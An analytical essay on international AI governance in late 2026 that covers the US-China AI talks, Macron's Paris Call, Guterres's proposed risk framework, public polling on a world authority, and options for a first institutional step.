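Expectations for the US-China AI talks in November were modest but specific. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

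Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This is wider than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because a commander who approves an AI system's plan in two seconds would count as involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

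BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, without listing any. The accounts in AsiaOne, The Straits Times and Global Times mention no such agreement, so the claim deserves little weight. They don't describe a formal session of the dialogue either. The visible results in November were a principle about military AI and a renewed promise to cooperate. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote use of advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry was threatening to retaliate. The leaders were due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

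### Paris and Barbados

President Macron of France opened the Paris Call for signature on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it that day, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had joined, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). Macron wanted governments to make the call's principles a condition of access to their markets. Companies that did not follow the principles could then be shut out, so the call would affect American companies whether or not Washington approved.

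On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN held with Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build up their own safety institutions.

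The request has weak backing so far. The hosts' declaration contains no firm promises of money, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the terms of sale should let countries that buy access to an AI model cut it off in an emergency, which would not require a world body. Small states could demand such a clause together, but it would not stop a dangerous model running elsewhere.

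| Initiative | Subject | Most it would create | Who had agreed by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian Call | Frontier AI | An institution for standards and verification | 32 states and the European Commission, to explore it |
| US-China channel | AI incidents | Warnings between two governments | Both governments, without public details |
| Paris Call | AI | Outside testing and shared alerts, both voluntary | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders |
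| Guterres's framework | AI | Common standards with independent oversight, but no treaty | No state, as a formal commitment |

All four concern AI alone, and none would let an international body license or punish anyone. Guterres came nearest to a wider view shortly before the General Assembly opened, when he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, but he asked for a framework on only one of them. His list also shows how the scope of a mandate over "existential" threats could shift, since it includes inequality but omits nuclear weapons and pandemics.

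In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments declined to give UN Secretary-General António Guterres standing authority over shocks of every kind. Supporters of an all-risk authority could argue that governments always start with the danger in the news, but that would not explain this decision.

### What people tell pollsters

The public seems much more willing than governments. In 2017 the polling company ComRes surveyed 8,101 adults in Australia, Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, and 71% supported a new international organisation that could make enforceable decisions on global risks. In 2020 a survey by the company Novus found 67% support across ten countries. The Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes reform of global governance, paid for both surveys.

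With samples of this size, chance alone would move the overall figures by only a point or two. But the drop from 71% to 67% still doesn't show that support fell, because the two surveys covered different sets of countries. The wording is a bigger problem, because "enforceable decisions on global risks" sounds sensible to almost anyone, and people can agree without having thought about who would enforce a decision against their own country. High average support across countries also doesn't mean that any particular country would consent. In China, survey answers are a poor guide to what the government would have to do, since no voter can punish it for refusing.

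Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed over 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). They gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a world government to measure how the descriptions affected support. Support rose when the description made the government democratic, and when it limited the government to global issues such as climate change. With those features, supporters outnumbered opponents in most of the countries, and the United States was the main exception.

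This suggests that the public might support a limited mandate but that ratifying it would be difficult. People seem to like limits such as the specimen mandate's closed list of activities. They may be less keen on its voting system, because governments would cast the votes and people might not call that democratic. Opinion in the country where the idea is least popular matters more than opinion elsewhere, because that country can veto Charter amendments and has a great many of the world's AI chips.

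### How much of the support would last

No survey has tested this particular authority against its costs and its critics, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring cases.

*Costs.* In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of invented climate treaties and asked which they preferred. People were less likely to support a treaty that cost their household more, and more likely to support one that more countries had joined or that set a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. So small penalties need not put voters off, at least if other countries face them too. The specimen authority's budget would cost each American less than a dollar a year, but its rules could cost far more if they raised fuel prices or held back an AI product that people wanted.

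Public support for a world authority could fall once opponents campaign against it. In polls early in 2005, about 60% of French people with an opinion supported the proposed European constitution. Opponents then linked it to unemployment and distant officials, and 55% of voters rejected it in May. The yes side had lost about a quarter of its supporters in a few months. If a world authority lost the same share, support of 71% would fall to 53%, and support of 67% to 50%. Europeans had also lived with shared institutions for half a century by then, whereas nobody has experience of an all-risk authority.

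In August 1946, two months after Baruch's speech to the UN, pollsters asked Americans about turning the UN into a world government that would control the armed forces of all nations, including their own. Respondents favoured the idea by 54% to 24%, even though the question named one of the most sensitive powers a country could give up. More than 20 state legislatures later endorsed some form of world federation, but many withdrew their support after the Korean War began in 1950. Even sincere support for a strong global body can depend on which country is seen as the enemy at the time.

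A government thinking of joining could test all three at once for the price of an ordinary poll. It might randomly divide 8,000 adults into four groups of 2,000. The first group would see only the ComRes wording. The second would also see the cost, and the third would also see the best arguments against. The fourth would see the wording and a list of powers and votes, showing that foreign inspectors could enter the country's laboratories and that China would have about 17% of the votes. With groups of that size, a difference of more than about 3 points would probably not be due to chance. If support in the fourth group fell below half in the United States, the drafters should change the powers before spending years negotiating.

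### What to ask for first

No government is offering to give one global body authority over all existential risks, so anyone drafting a proposal has to choose a more limited first step. Whichever step they choose, governments may never go further.

The United States and China could begin by building trust with each other. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Limits on missiles took until 1972. Most of the researchers' draft treaties that start with the two powers assume a similar sequence. But a hotline is useful only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The new AI channel will have stalled if the two governments haven't named its staff, defined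 a reportable incident and held a practice alert by the end of 2027, or if a serious incident reaches the newspapers before it is reported through the channel.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a different starting point to the Security Council. He would begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and add systems for evaluating and verifying frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons, with or without AI, so the ban would be easy to sign but would add little by itself. If governments agree to the ban and leave verification to a working group, they will repeat the history of the convention, which was adopted without a verification system.

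Guterres's framework could grow into a framework convention. Governments followed the 1985 ozone convention with a binding protocol in 1987, but the 1992 climate convention had no protocol in force until 2005. Guterres's deadline is November 2027. If the text appears on time but includes no independent body to evaluate models, that would be a warning sign. Five years without a binding protocol would be a failure, given how fast the models change.

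A club could act sooner, and the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call are its obvious founders. They could set up a joint testing institute and refuse to buy models that it had not examined. Progress would be better measured by how many signatories had changed their own laws or paid for an evaluator than by how many had signed, since signing requires neither. If none had done so after a year, or if they exempted any American or Chinese company that objected, the club would have no practical effect.

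Creating an AI agency and widening its mandate later would come closest to an all-risk authority. The IAEA's history gives this plan mixed support. Its inspection powers grew a great deal between 1957 and 1997, but governments never extended them to another kind of danger. European integration did spread, from coal and steel in 1952 to trade, currency and borders, through new treaties that each member had to ratify. An AI agency's founding treaty could provide for the same process, and pathogens would be the natural second subject because AI and biological risks overlap. Governments should add them only after inspectors have worked inside American and Chinese data centres. If the agency's members start debating pandemics or the climate before then, they are probably widening the mandate because they can't enforce the existing one.
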